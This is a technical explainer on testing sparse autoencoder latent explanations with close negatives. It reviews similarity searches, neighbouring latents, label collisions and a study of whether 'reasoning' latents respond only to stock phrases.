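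The drop with a random encoder suggests that the score measures something. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) adds evidence from a similar test on 100 neurons, with ten activating and ten silent texts for each. A transformer that allows only a few neurons to fire at a time scored 0.866. A model of the same width without this restriction scored 0.667, and a small dense one scored 0.565, where guessing would give 0.5. The test can therefore distinguish neurons with a describable pattern from neurons without one, but it is much less capable of detecting descriptions that are too broad. For example, "the word stop" has a 91% chance of producing no false alarms on ten random silent texts.

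Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the random-transformer or partly random SAE experiments with close negatives. Such a test might not favour the trained models. If a latent fires on every "papers", the explanation "the word papers" would pass a test with close negatives about essays, journals and court documents. A more abstract explanation from a trained model can be slightly wrong in more ways, so its score could fall further.

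## Finding close negatives in existing text

A tester can write close negatives or look for them in existing text. Starting with existing text usually takes less work, because the explanation pipeline has already run millions of tokens through the language model and recorded where each latent fires. The tester then looks through the text where a latent did not fire and picks out the passages most similar to those where it did.

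Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) introduced a search of this kind in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They argue that generated explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They use similarity to find close negative sentences, and report that these falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. The paper also proposes a structured format for explanations and a tree-based method for refining them. Their search addresses the problem that broad explanations can score well on detection, which McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls a recall bias.

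Close negatives have not become the default. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, from August 2026, still scores explanations against random negatives. Yet its own experiment picks out latents that fire on a prompt containing a noun but not on a prompt that joins the noun to an adjective, so the second prompt is already a close negative for each of these latents. Even against random text, these latents tended weakly towards the lowest mean scores.

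### Preparing the silent text

The corpus determines which contrasts a search can find, and it also strongly affects how many latents have any activating texts. In the SAE with 131,000 latents that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of latents never fired on web text, compared with 1% on the Pile, an older mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data. Using 1,024-token stretches of the web text instead of 256-token ones reduced the 15% to 5%.

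EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the Delphi library, recommends recording activations over at least ten million tokens. Ten million tokens make 312,500 windows of 32 tokens. If the contrast that would refute an explanation occurs in one window in a million, a corpus of this size has about a 73% chance of containing no example. An English-only corpus won't contain the French sentences that exposed the "living rooms" label, however good the search. The search returns its top 50 texts even when the corpus has no counterexample, and they may look like a demanding test. If even the best-ranked texts are not very similar to the activating ones, the corpus may lack the contrast. The tester then needs a different corpus or has to construct the counterexamples, as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026)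 does with the help of a language model.

For every window, the tester records the latent's highest activation and the token where it occurs. The model may have processed 256 tokens, so words before the window can affect whether the latent fires inside it, but the scorer gets only the window's 32 tokens. The latent might not fire on a window containing "don't stop" only because of something two sentences earlier, and the scorer could not predict that from the window alone, however good the explanation. The tester can remove most of these cases by running the model again on the short window by itself and keeping only windows where the latent does not fire in either run.

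The tester also has to decide when a latent counts as inactive. The safest rule is to require an activation of exactly zero at every token in the window. Some tests require more than a nonzero activation for positive texts. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 positive and 64 negative texts per latent, and takes the positives only from the upper half of the activation range. This is reasonable if texts from the lower half are left out of the test, but using them as negatives would seriously undermine it.

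Treating weak activations as negatives does more damage with close negatives than with random ones. Texts that activate a latent weakly are rare in the corpus, so a random sample contains hardly any. But they often resemble the texts that activate it strongly, so a search for close negatives ranks them at the top. If ten of 50 supposed negatives are really weak activations, even a perfect explanation with a perfect scorer will have a false-alarm rate of 20%.

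Even when a latent's activation is truly zero, the latent may have narrowly missed the top K in a TopK SAE, or the threshold in a JumpReLU SAE. Also recording the value before the cut-off lets the tester see how many negatives narrowly missed being positives.

### Similarity to the activating texts

The most common way to measure closeness uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The likeness of two texts with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

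$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that a tester could copy. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that is trained on two models at once.) The method joins all of a latent's activating examples into one string and embeds it with a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It then compares this embedding with that of every window in the corpus and keeps the most similar windows on which the latent does not fire. The scorer receives these windows together with 30 new activating examples, ten from each third of the activation range.

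Delphi offers a similar search, and its example uses the same embedding model. It embeds the activating and silent texts and builds an index with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, to find silent texts near the activating ones.

When a latent fires on two unrelated kinds of text, joining all the examples into one string tends to give an embedding somewhere between the two. In the simplest case, the two kinds have embeddings at right angles and the joined string lies halfway between them. A text purely of one kind then has a similarity of 0.71 to the string, while a text that mixes the two can reach 1, so the search would rank odd mixtures above close neighbours of either kind. Searching from each activating example separately avoids this. It also avoids losing the later examples, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default ignores anything beyond the first 256 word pieces of its input.

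This kind of search is good at finding omitted conditions within a topic. If a latent fires on complaints about hotels and its label is "hotels", the nearest texts that don't activate it will probably include favourable hotel reviews. The search is worse at finding conditions about wording. The activating texts for the "stop" latent might be about songs, traffic and exercise, so their nearest neighbours will be about the same topics, and many won't contain the word "stop". The label correctly predicts that the latent won't fire on these texts, which raises the label's score.

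The crosscoder paper calls scoring against topically similar negatives strictly harder than scoring against random ones. This is probably true on average, but a text on a similar topic may not contain what the explanation claims. A search can therefore return 50 texts that look close to a reader but don't test the explanation.

### Shared words

For the "stop" latent, a plain word search works better. The tester lists the tokens on which the latent fires most often, then collects text windows that contain those tokens but in which the latent does not fire. Bricken and colleagues did something similar when they showed their explainer a latent's strongest tokens in other contexts.

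A latent from the Kronecker paper shows where this would be useful. Its printed example is a news sentence about a politician, where it fires on "said", "in" and "statement". The explanation is "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers", which scored 0.84 on detection. Taken literally, this explanation covers nearly every sentence in a newspaper. Windows that contain "said in" but don't activate the latent, such as "said in an interview", would show whether it depends on the formal statement, and would take very little effort to collect.

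Word search fails when the explanation wrongly extends to texts that use different words. For example, it would skip a paragraph about espresso that could show whether the "coffee" latent responds only to the letters "coff". The method also helps little with a latent that fires on commas or on hundreds of different tokens.

### Similarity to the explanation

A search could find the espresso paragraph by embedding the explanation itself and retrieving the nearest texts that don't activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues use the same comparison to score explanations. They treat the explanation as a search query and check whether activating texts rank above non-activating ones, at an estimated cost of $50 per 100,000 latents.

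Its weakness is that an embedding of an explanation captures what the explanation is about, which can differ from what it claims. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, for which an existing method had produced an explanation about third-person singular verbs. A search with that phrase would probably return grammar lessons. "Add -s to most verbs after he, she or it" is about such verbs but doesn't contain one. (Nobody needs a search to refute this particular explanation, since a large share of random texts contain a third-person singular verb.)

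Indirect evidence suggests that this is a general problem. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well explanations matched texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for the embedding score. Replacing the 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one didn't significantly improve the scores. These correlations compare scores for whole explanations, not individual search results, but they suggest that a text's similarity to an explanation is only a rough guide to whether the text fits it.

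### Texts that activate a neighbouring latent

The SAE can supply close negatives without an embedding model. Two latents with similar decoder directions make similar contributions to the reconstruction, so texts that activate only one of them are candidate negatives for testing an explanation of the other. Ronge and colleagues' five coffee latents from a single layer are the kind of neighbours that could supply negatives for each other in this way.

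This works only if the neighbour is similar. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose show a language model four texts that activate a latent and one "intruder" that does not, and ask it to find the intruder. They draw intruders from texts that activate other latents. Nearly every text activates some latent, so an intruder chosen this way isn't necessarily similar to the other four texts.

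*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does choose similar neighbours, and gives the clearest published comparison of scores on the two kinds of negative. The table shows the paper's mean detection AUROC for 100 randomly chosen latents from a standard SAE on each of eight language models. Each column is headed by the model that wrote the explanations, and the other model did the scoring.

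| SAE trained on | Qwen explains, random | Qwen explains, harder | Mistral explains, random | Mistral explains, harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
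| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

All 16 scores fell, by between 0.04 and 0.16. They stayed well above 0.5, so the explanations still carried some information about when their latents fire. But many of the differences between models disappeared. With Qwen explaining, the SAE for Gemma-2-9B had the highest score against random negatives, 0.08 above the one for GPT-2. Against the harder negatives it scored slightly lower than GPT-2's. The choice of explainer also stopped mattering. Averaged over the eight models, Qwen's explanations scored 0.79 and Mistral's 0.76 against random negatives, while both scored 0.68 against the harder ones. (The scorer changed along with the explainer, so the gap of 0.03 may not have come from the explanations at all.)

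The harder negatives can also change which SAE appears better. The study proposes a modified SAE, trained after removing one dominant direction from the activations, and compares the 100 latents in each SAE whose removal harms the language model most. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral as the explainer, the modified SAE scored 0.699 against random negatives and the standard one 0.586, a difference unlikely to be noise (95% interval 0.064 to 0.158). Against the harder negatives, the scores were 0.621 and 0.625. With Qwen as the explainer, the modified SAE still led clearly, 0.629 to 0.509, so its advantage depends on which model writes and scores the explanations.

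In the same comparison, the standard SAE's score rose from 0.586 to 0.625 when the negatives were supposed to get harder. A neighbour's texts aren't always harder for the scorer, which is a good reason to report both scores for every SAE.

This method finds explanations that fit a latent and its neighbour equally well. It can't find a contrast that the dictionary has no latent for, and the list of neighbours changes if someone trains a new SAE. Absorption also affects it more often than it affects the other methods, because the neighbour that supplies a text may be the more specific latent that fired in place of the one being tested.

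### Neighbours with the same label

McCann studied the extreme case, in which several latents have the same label, and calls it descriptive collision. The study used 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labeled by hand for an earlier project. These latents have 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" appears on 101 latents.

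That last figure is less worrying than it sounds, because the 101 latents come from two language models and 18 combinations of layer and component (McCann's text calls these 18 layers). Many of them belong to different SAEs, and a model might well represent plural nouns in several layers. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless for this reason. The label "she" is more worrying because it appears on ten latents at a single site. The collection is also narrow. The 15 most repeated labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so the 82.1% is a poor estimate for SAE latents in general. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide more often, but has not measured this.

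Some labels come with notes that can help a tester find close negatives. One latent labelled "plural nouns" has the note "algebra contexts", and another has "scientific and coding contexts". If the first latent fires on plural nouns only in algebra, then plural nouns in a recipe are close negatives for it, and the quickest way to find them may be to look at where another latent with the same label fires.

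McCann also argues that ordinary detection can't reveal a collision, but this holds only when the two latents fire on exactly the same texts in the test set. In that case they must get the same score, because a detection score depends only on the explanation, which they share, and on which texts activate the latent. McCann calls this point trivial. If the test set includes a text that activates only one of the latents, the shared explanation makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong about one of them, so detection can expose the collision. Random negatives rarely include such texts.

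McCann's proposal, discrimination scoring, puts such texts into the test on purpose. For a latent $f$, the tester first finds the $k$ other latents with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. If $f$ fires on 1,000 texts, a neighbour $g$ on 800, and both on 600, the similarity is 600/1,200, or 0.5. That leaves 400 texts that activate only $f$ and 200 that activate only $g$. The tester draws pairs with one text from each group, and a language model $J$ estimates from the explanation $E(f)$ how likely $f$ is to fire on each text:

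$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^{+},E(f)) > J(t^{-},E(f))\,\big]$$

Here $t^{+}$ activates only $f$ and $t^{-}$ activates only $g$. An explanation that fits both latents equally well should score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, a latent needs 32 pairs, which McCann estimates takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

McCann defines the method but does not run it, so there are no scores to judge it by. The formula gives no credit for ties, so if the language model answers only yes or no, an explanation that suits both latents could score close to 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half, as AUROC does, would fix this. Choosing neighbours by Jaccard similarity could also miss closely related latents. For example, a latent for English sentences about living rooms and one for French sentences about them may never fire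 on the same text, so their Jaccard similarity would be zero even if their decoder directions were close.

An alternative that needs no new judgments is to divide the detection score by the number of latents that share the label. This would lower the score for "plural nouns" from 0.95 to 0.009. However, it penalises a label for how other latents are labelled, and rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty.

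### One latent and four candidates

One real label to practise on is Neuronpedia's for latent 1943, which describes it as firing on web development instructions. According to *SAEExplainer*, the latent responds much more narrowly, to code in the programming language Dart, and particularly to objects such as "package:flutter" and "Zone". (Flutter is a toolkit for building apps in Dart.) Texts generated from the Neuronpedia label did not activate the latent, whereas texts from the narrower explanation activated it strongly.

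The four candidates below and their activations are invented. In this example, the latent's activation typically reaches about 20 on Dart code, and the tester has carelessly counted anything below 1 as inactive.

| Candidate | Found through | Highest activation | Does the Neuronpedia label predict firing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Open index.html and add a script tag before the closing body tag." | Similarity to the label | 0 | Yes |
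| "The city paid a web development firm to rebuild its tourism site." | Similarity to the label | 0 | No |
| "In an Angular project, import zone.js first, then fork the current Zone." | The shared word "Zone" | 0 | Yes |
| "Add the package:flutter import at the top of main.dart." | Similarity to activating texts | 0.8 | Yes |

The sentence about index.html is a good close negative. It is plainly a web development instruction, so the label wrongly predicts that the feature will activate. The sentence about the tourism site is also a valid negative, but it doesn't expose a flaw in the label. It shares the topic but gives no instructions, so the label correctly predicts that the feature will not activate.

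The Angular sentence refutes the Neuronpedia label. It also counts against the alternative explanation "the word Zone", because the latent does not activate on it. Angular is a framework for building websites in a different language from Dart, but its zone.js library uses the same word.

The latent fires weakly on the Flutter sentence, so the sentence isn't a negative, but the careless limit makes it look like one. If it stayed in the test, it would count as a false alarm against both the Neuronpedia label and "code in Dart", which may be correct. None of the four candidates distinguishes "code in Dart" from "code for phone apps". To tell them apart, the tester needs app code in another language, such as Kotlin or Swift, and the easiest way to find some might be through a neighbouring latent that fires on such code.

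The tester should fix the search rule in advance and keep every text it returns, except duplicates and texts that turn out to activate the feature. The tourism sentence should therefore stay, even though the label doesn't cover it. If the tester kept only the candidates that the label covers, every remaining text would be a false alarm by construction, whether the label was good or bad.

A low false-alarm rate can then mean that the label is precise, or that the search returned only tourism sites. To tell which, the tester can score a label made deliberately too broad, much as Oikarinen and colleagues enlarged their concepts. If "computer programming" gets hardly any false alarms on the negatives for latent 1943, those negatives can't detect a broad label, and a low rate for "code in Dart" is very weak evidence that the label is precise. Reading about 20 of the negatives will usually show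 why.

### Near-copies

Web text is full of repeated material, such as licence notices, menus and product templates, and a similarity search tends to return many copies of it. If 40 of 50 negatives come from one template, how the scorer rates that template determines 80% of the false-alarm rate, and the test contains only about 11 different texts. Overlapping windows from one document cause the same problem. Taking at most one window from each document, and dropping negatives that share a long run of words with another negative, removes most of this duplication.

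The same filter shouldn't be used to remove negatives that resemble activating texts. A text that doesn't activate the latent but differs by a single word from one that does may be the best negative in the corpus, because it shows which word the activation depends on. The exception is a window with identical wording in both groups. Something outside the window must have caused the difference in activation, so the scorer can't get both copies right.

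### Negatives that favour one explainer

Many people use these tests to compare two explainers, and their choice of negatives can decide which one scores higher. Suppose one explainer describes latent 1943 as "web development instructions" and another describes it as "the word Zone". If the tester picks the 50 texts that best match the first explanation among those that don't activate the latent, nearly all of them will be false alarms for that explanation and almost none for the second. If the tester instead picks 50 non-activating texts that contain "Zone", about parking zones and time zones, the result reverses. Both explanations are wrong, but the one used to choose the negatives will score worse. A fair comparison scores both explanations on both sets, or takes the negatives from a search that used neither explanation.

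A subtler version of this problem can arise in Delphi, EleutherAI's library. When a user switches on the FAISS search, Delphi also switches to a different explainer, which receives silent texts alongside activating ones. In the documentation's example, it receives up to 15 activating texts and five silent ones. Including silent texts is a sensible way to discourage broad explanations, but one setting then changes both the explainer and the test. If the average score stays the same after the switch, better explanations may have offset the harder negatives.

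Comparing the new explainer with the default one on the same FAISS negatives is fairer, but the new explainer still has an advantage because it was shown non-activating texts chosen by the same embedding model. Some of its lead may come from learning which texts that model places close together. Testing both explainers on texts that activate a neighbouring latent would show how much of the lead remains when the negatives are chosen another way.

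## Writing counterexamples to order: the test of "reasoning" latents

Searching a corpus is a poor way to test some explanations, such as the claim that a latent detects reasoning. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this chain of thought has stock phrases, such as "wait" and "first, I need to". If a latent fires on chains of thought but not on ordinary web text, it may be responding to the reasoning or only to the phrases. To find out which, a tester needs reasoning written without the stock phrases, as well as text that uses them but contains no reasoning. A corpus may contain few clean examples of either, so someone has to write them.

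### Small edits and paraphrases

One method is to take a text that activates the latent and change a single thing. Suppose the "stop" latent fires on "Please don't stop the music", and the tester replaces "don't" with "do". If the latent no longer fires, the explanation "the word stop" is wrong about the new sentence, and the tester knows which word made the difference. A sentence about a bus stop would expose the same error, but it differs from the original in so many ways that the cause would be harder to identify.

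An edit can change more than the tester intended, so it helps to check that the model still handles the text normally. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) includes such a check, on a task where the model predicts which of two named people a sentence will mention next. When the prompts were changed to use places and objects that the SAE had not seen in training, the model preferred the right name by almost the same margin as before (3.47, down from 3.73). The effects of removing single latents varied more. Since the model could still do the task, that variation can't be explained by the model failing to follow the new prompts.

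Paraphrasing changes most of the wording but keeps the meaning, so it is the natural test for a latent whose explanation names an idea. A latent that tracks particular words will often stop activating on the paraphrase. The risk is that the meaning changes too. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that accepted two medical questions as paraphrases only if a clinical embedding model gave them a similarity above 0.95. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't replace reading the pairs. "Is there a fracture?" and "Is there no fracture?" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model might well rate them as close.

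### Siblings from a taxonomy

A tester can use a taxonomy to find near neighbours. Dogs and horses are siblings because both are mammals, and snakes are more distant relatives because they are animals but not mammals. For each sentence below, the tester knows in advance what three possible explanations predict.

| Sentence | "dogs" | "mammals" | "animals" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog is a mammal. | fires | fires | fires |
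| The horse is a mammal. | silent | fires | fires |
| The snake is a reptile. | silent | silent | fires |
| The oak is a tree. | silent | silent | silent |

If the latent fires only on the first sentence, the horse is a close negative that rules out the explanation "mammals", and the horse and the snake each rule out "animals". The tester should read the activation at the animal's name, because the word "mammal" later in the sentence could activate the latent by itself.

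An exploratory test of the public labels for Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, used 111 sentences of this form. It took the five latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that fired most strongly on each animal's name, then used simple text matching to check whether their labels mentioned the animal, its class or animals in general. Of the 555 labels, 461 (83%) mentioned none of these, 78 mentioned animals in general, and 16 mentioned the class or the particular animal.

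This is weak evidence that the labels are wrong. The text matching would wrongly reject "equine terms" as a label for a latent that fires on "horse". A latent for definitions, or for the subject of a sentence, could also correctly fire on "dog". The test looked only at latents that fired, so it could reveal misses but not false alarms. Finding false alarms would require picking a latent by its label, such as "mammals", and testing it on bats and whales as well as dogs.

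### Running every candidate

A person or language model writing a text can only guess whether the latent will fire on it. *SAEExplainer* includes a prompt for generating test sentences with a language model. The sentences should be 15 to 30 words long, match an explanation unambiguously and activate the latent strongly. If one of them doesn't activate the latent, it is a close negative, even though it was meant to be a positive. A sentence meant to be a negative can also activate the latent, as the coffin sentences would for the "coffee" latent.

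The tester has to run every candidate text through the language model and the SAE, then sort the texts by their activations. A capital letter, a leading space or the formatting of a chat message can change the tokens, so the tester should give the model exactly the text that the scorer will get later.

The activation shows only whether the latent fired. Someone who neither wrote the text nor knows its activation should judge separately whether the text fits the explanation. This is usually easy for a concept like "dogs", but for "reasoning" it is the hardest part of the test.

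### Choosing 100 candidates

Several groups have reported latents related to reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that amplifying latents that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the model's reasoning 20.5% longer. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that copying a small set of latents from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one raised the probability of the answer.

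Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents of this general kind respond to reasoning itself. They set three conditions for what they call a genuine reasoning feature:

- it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text;
- it does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore";
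- its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the wording and style but keeps the logic.

To find candidates that might meet the first condition, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 texts from the Pile. The reasoning came from one of two collections. The first, s1K, contains hard mathematics problems with worked solutions by Gemini and DeepSeek models. The second, General Inquiry, covers a wider range of questions, many of them easy. Ma and colleagues shortened every text to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in it. They then computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the typical spread:

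$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If a latent averages 6 on reasoning and 2 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 5, then $d$ is 0.8. The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their mean $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the main experiments, which by convention is a medium to large effect.

Many of the candidates were still poor detectors of reasoning. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also ranked the latents by AUROC, and the best 100 averaged 0.667. A typical candidate would therefore activate more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random Pile text only about two times in three. Shortening the texts may be part of the reason. Sixty-four tokens are roughly 50 words, and if they come from the start of a solution, they may contain a statement of the plan and very little of the reasoning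 that follows.

The two collections also yielded largely different latents. In the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 latents, depending on the model and layer. This small overlap is easier to explain if each list reflects the style of its collection than if both consist mainly of general reasoning latents.

### Injecting tokens

The second condition is that a reasoning latent shouldn't fire on stock phrases alone. To test it, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which each candidate had the highest mean activation, together with its strongest two- and three-token sequences. They then inserted some of these into texts from the Pile in eight ways, including putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, and inserting sequences that kept some of the usual context. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token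 text.

For each method, they compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 injected ones, again using Cohen's $d$. The method with the largest effect decided how they classified the latent. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, with candidates chosen on s1K:

| Class | Effect of the strongest injection | Latents out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more, $p$ < 0.01 | 23 |
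| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 6 |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p$ < 0.05 | 16 |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or $p$ of 0.05 or more | 55 |

In this configuration (a particular model, layer and reasoning collection), 45 of the 100 candidates were sensitive to injected tokens. That was the lowest figure among the 14 main configurations, and the highest was 90. The abstract gives a range of 45% to 90% for all 22 configurations, but that range fits only the main 14. With the eight from the appendices included, the range is 43% to 96%.

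The abstract also describes these latents as "activating" after the injection, which is too strong for some of them. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 1,036 (74%) were in one of the three sensitive classes, but 255 of those were only weakly token-driven. If both sets of activations followed a bell curve with the same spread, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random injected text activated the latent more strongly than a random ordinary one only 56% of the time. Real activations don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide to how small the effect can be. The 614 latents in the strongest class, 44% of all candidates, are better evidence.

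For the configuration in the table, the effect of injection looks much smaller in the medians than in the means. The mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, and Ma and colleagues describe the last two as equal. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only about a third of the gap in medians between ordinary and reasoning text. A few latents with very large activations probably account for the near-equal means.

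Results also varied widely between models. On the two Gemma 2 models, even the strongest injection had an average effect of only 0.21 to 0.29. With General Inquiry, only one of the 100 candidates in Gemma 2 2B was fully token-driven.

### A language model writes both kinds of counterexample

A latent can pass the injection test and still depend on wording, if it needs a longer phrase or a style that three tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the remaining latents to Gemini 3 Pro, which worked in rounds:

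1. Gemini receives the latent's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts on which it fires, with the activation at each token. It proposes a hypothesis about the pattern that the latent detects.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrases five of the strongest reasoning texts, keeping their meaning and reasoning but changing their vocabulary, syntax or style.
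3. The tested model and its SAE process all ten texts. A text without reasoning succeeds as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeds 50% of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase succeeds if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.
4. The rounds continue until there are at least three successes of each kind, or until the tenth round. Gemini then reviews the evidence and decides whether the latent is a genuine reasoning latent or a confound.

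Ma and colleagues count the latent's errors as a detector of reasoning. They call a text without reasoning that activates the latent a false positive, and a paraphrase that contains reasoning but leaves the latent silent a false negative. If we instead count the errors of the explanation "reasoning" as a predictor of activation, the first is a miss and the second is a false alarm. Only the silent paraphrases are close negatives. The latent counts as silent when its activation is below 5% of the maximum, so the activation may not be exactly zero.

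Latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B fires on descriptions of simple sums, such as how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more. Through the loop, Gemini concluded that the latent responds to the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". One of the texts that activated it begins "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." A paraphrase of the marble problem that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" did not activate it, though it keeps every step of the addition.

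Together these two texts are strong evidence against "reasoning" as an explanation of latent 4010. They are less conclusive about the new explanation. Gemini gave nearly the same explanation for latent 13167, from the same SAE, and nothing in the published examples shows how the two latents differ.

Ma and colleagues ran the loop on up to 20 context-dependent latents in each main configuration, for a total of 248 of the 364 that remained. Gemini classified none of them as genuine and 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also classified none of another 117 latents from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models as genuine. Common confounds were opening phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and the formal style of textbook explanations.

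### Why sparsity could favour the phrases

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose that the activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue of size $a$ in a fixed direction $v_1$, such as the trace left by the word "wait". The second part, $g$, represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, has a typical overall size of $b$, and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, all orthogonal to each other and to $v_1$. The dictionary contains all $n + 1$ of these directions exactly, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty.

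With such a dictionary, the best code treats each direction separately. It moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and sets any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue is one large coordinate, so it loses little. The varied part consists of many small coordinates, each with a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, these shrink while the cut-off stays the same, so most of them are set to zero.

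The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the varied part's energy (its average squared size) that survives:

$$\text{share retained} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Take $\lambda/b = 0.2$ as an example. The cut-off is then $0.1b$. With 100 directions, a typical coordinate is also about $0.1b$, and roughly a third of them exceed the cut-off. With 900 directions, a typical coordinate is a third of that size, and only about one in 370 exceeds it. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives much lower values than the limit:

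| Directions in the varied part | Upper limit on energy retained | Exact value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue of size $b$ keeps 90% of its amplitude, or 81% of its energy, however many other directions there are. So even if the cue and the varied part start out equally large, the SAE will preserve most of the cue and lose nearly all of the varied part.

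The asymmetry is real, but its bearing on reasoning depends on what the mathematical model assumes. The mathematics does not require $v_1$ to be a phrase. If a language model had a stable direction meaning "this text is working something out", the theorem would predict that the SAE keeps it just as easily as it keeps "wait". Ma and colleagues assume that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning and that everything else varies without structure. The experiments have to show whether that is true of language models. Ma and colleagues say that the theorem only motivates the tests.

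The theorem also doesn't quite describe the SAEs in the main experiments, because it covers the penalty of the basic design and the Gemma 3 SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs. A similar effect is plausible, since their thresholds also discard small coordinates. A second theorem covers TopK SAEs, but its limit is loose. When up to ten latents can be active, the limit on how much of the varied energy survives is 19% with 900 directions, but above 100%, and therefore uninformative, with 100 directions.

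### Could any latent have passed?

None of the 248 latents tested was classified as a reasoning latent. This could be because there were none among them, or because the test rejects every latent, which is hard to dismiss given several features of the design.

In the injection stage, each latent had eight chances to fail, but luck probably explains few of the failures. With 500 texts in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero, and the chance that at least one of eight injections with no real effect would reach it is below 1%. The more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues report no injections of neutral tokens. Prepending tokens had the largest effect on about 70% of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, and some of that effect could come from putting any three odd tokens at the front of a text. Repeating the injections with equally common tokens that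 don't normally activate the latent would show how much.

Even if tokens such as "Wait," do activate the latent, it may still track reasoning. When "Wait," appears in the middle of a news story, the model might briefly predict a correction, and a latent that tracks corrections could reasonably fire there.

The loop also gives Gemini many attempts. Suppose a latent follows reasoning well enough that each text has only a 10% chance of working as a counterexample. Over ten rounds, Gemini would write 50 texts of each kind. If the attempts were independent, it would have a 79% chance of finding three successes of each kind, which is enough to end the search. Few explanations of any latent would pass such a test. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* that small deliberate changes to an input can alter the concepts an SAE detects.

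In practice, Gemini rarely needed ten rounds. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents (they don't explain why it isn't 248), and 115 of these finished within two. A latent with the 10% failure rate above would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing all six counterexamples in two rounds, so most of these were not good reasoning latents that happened to have a few exceptions. Three latents reached the ten-round limit, which suggests that Gemini didn't find all six counterexamples for them. They still count as confounds, since none of the latents was judged genuine.

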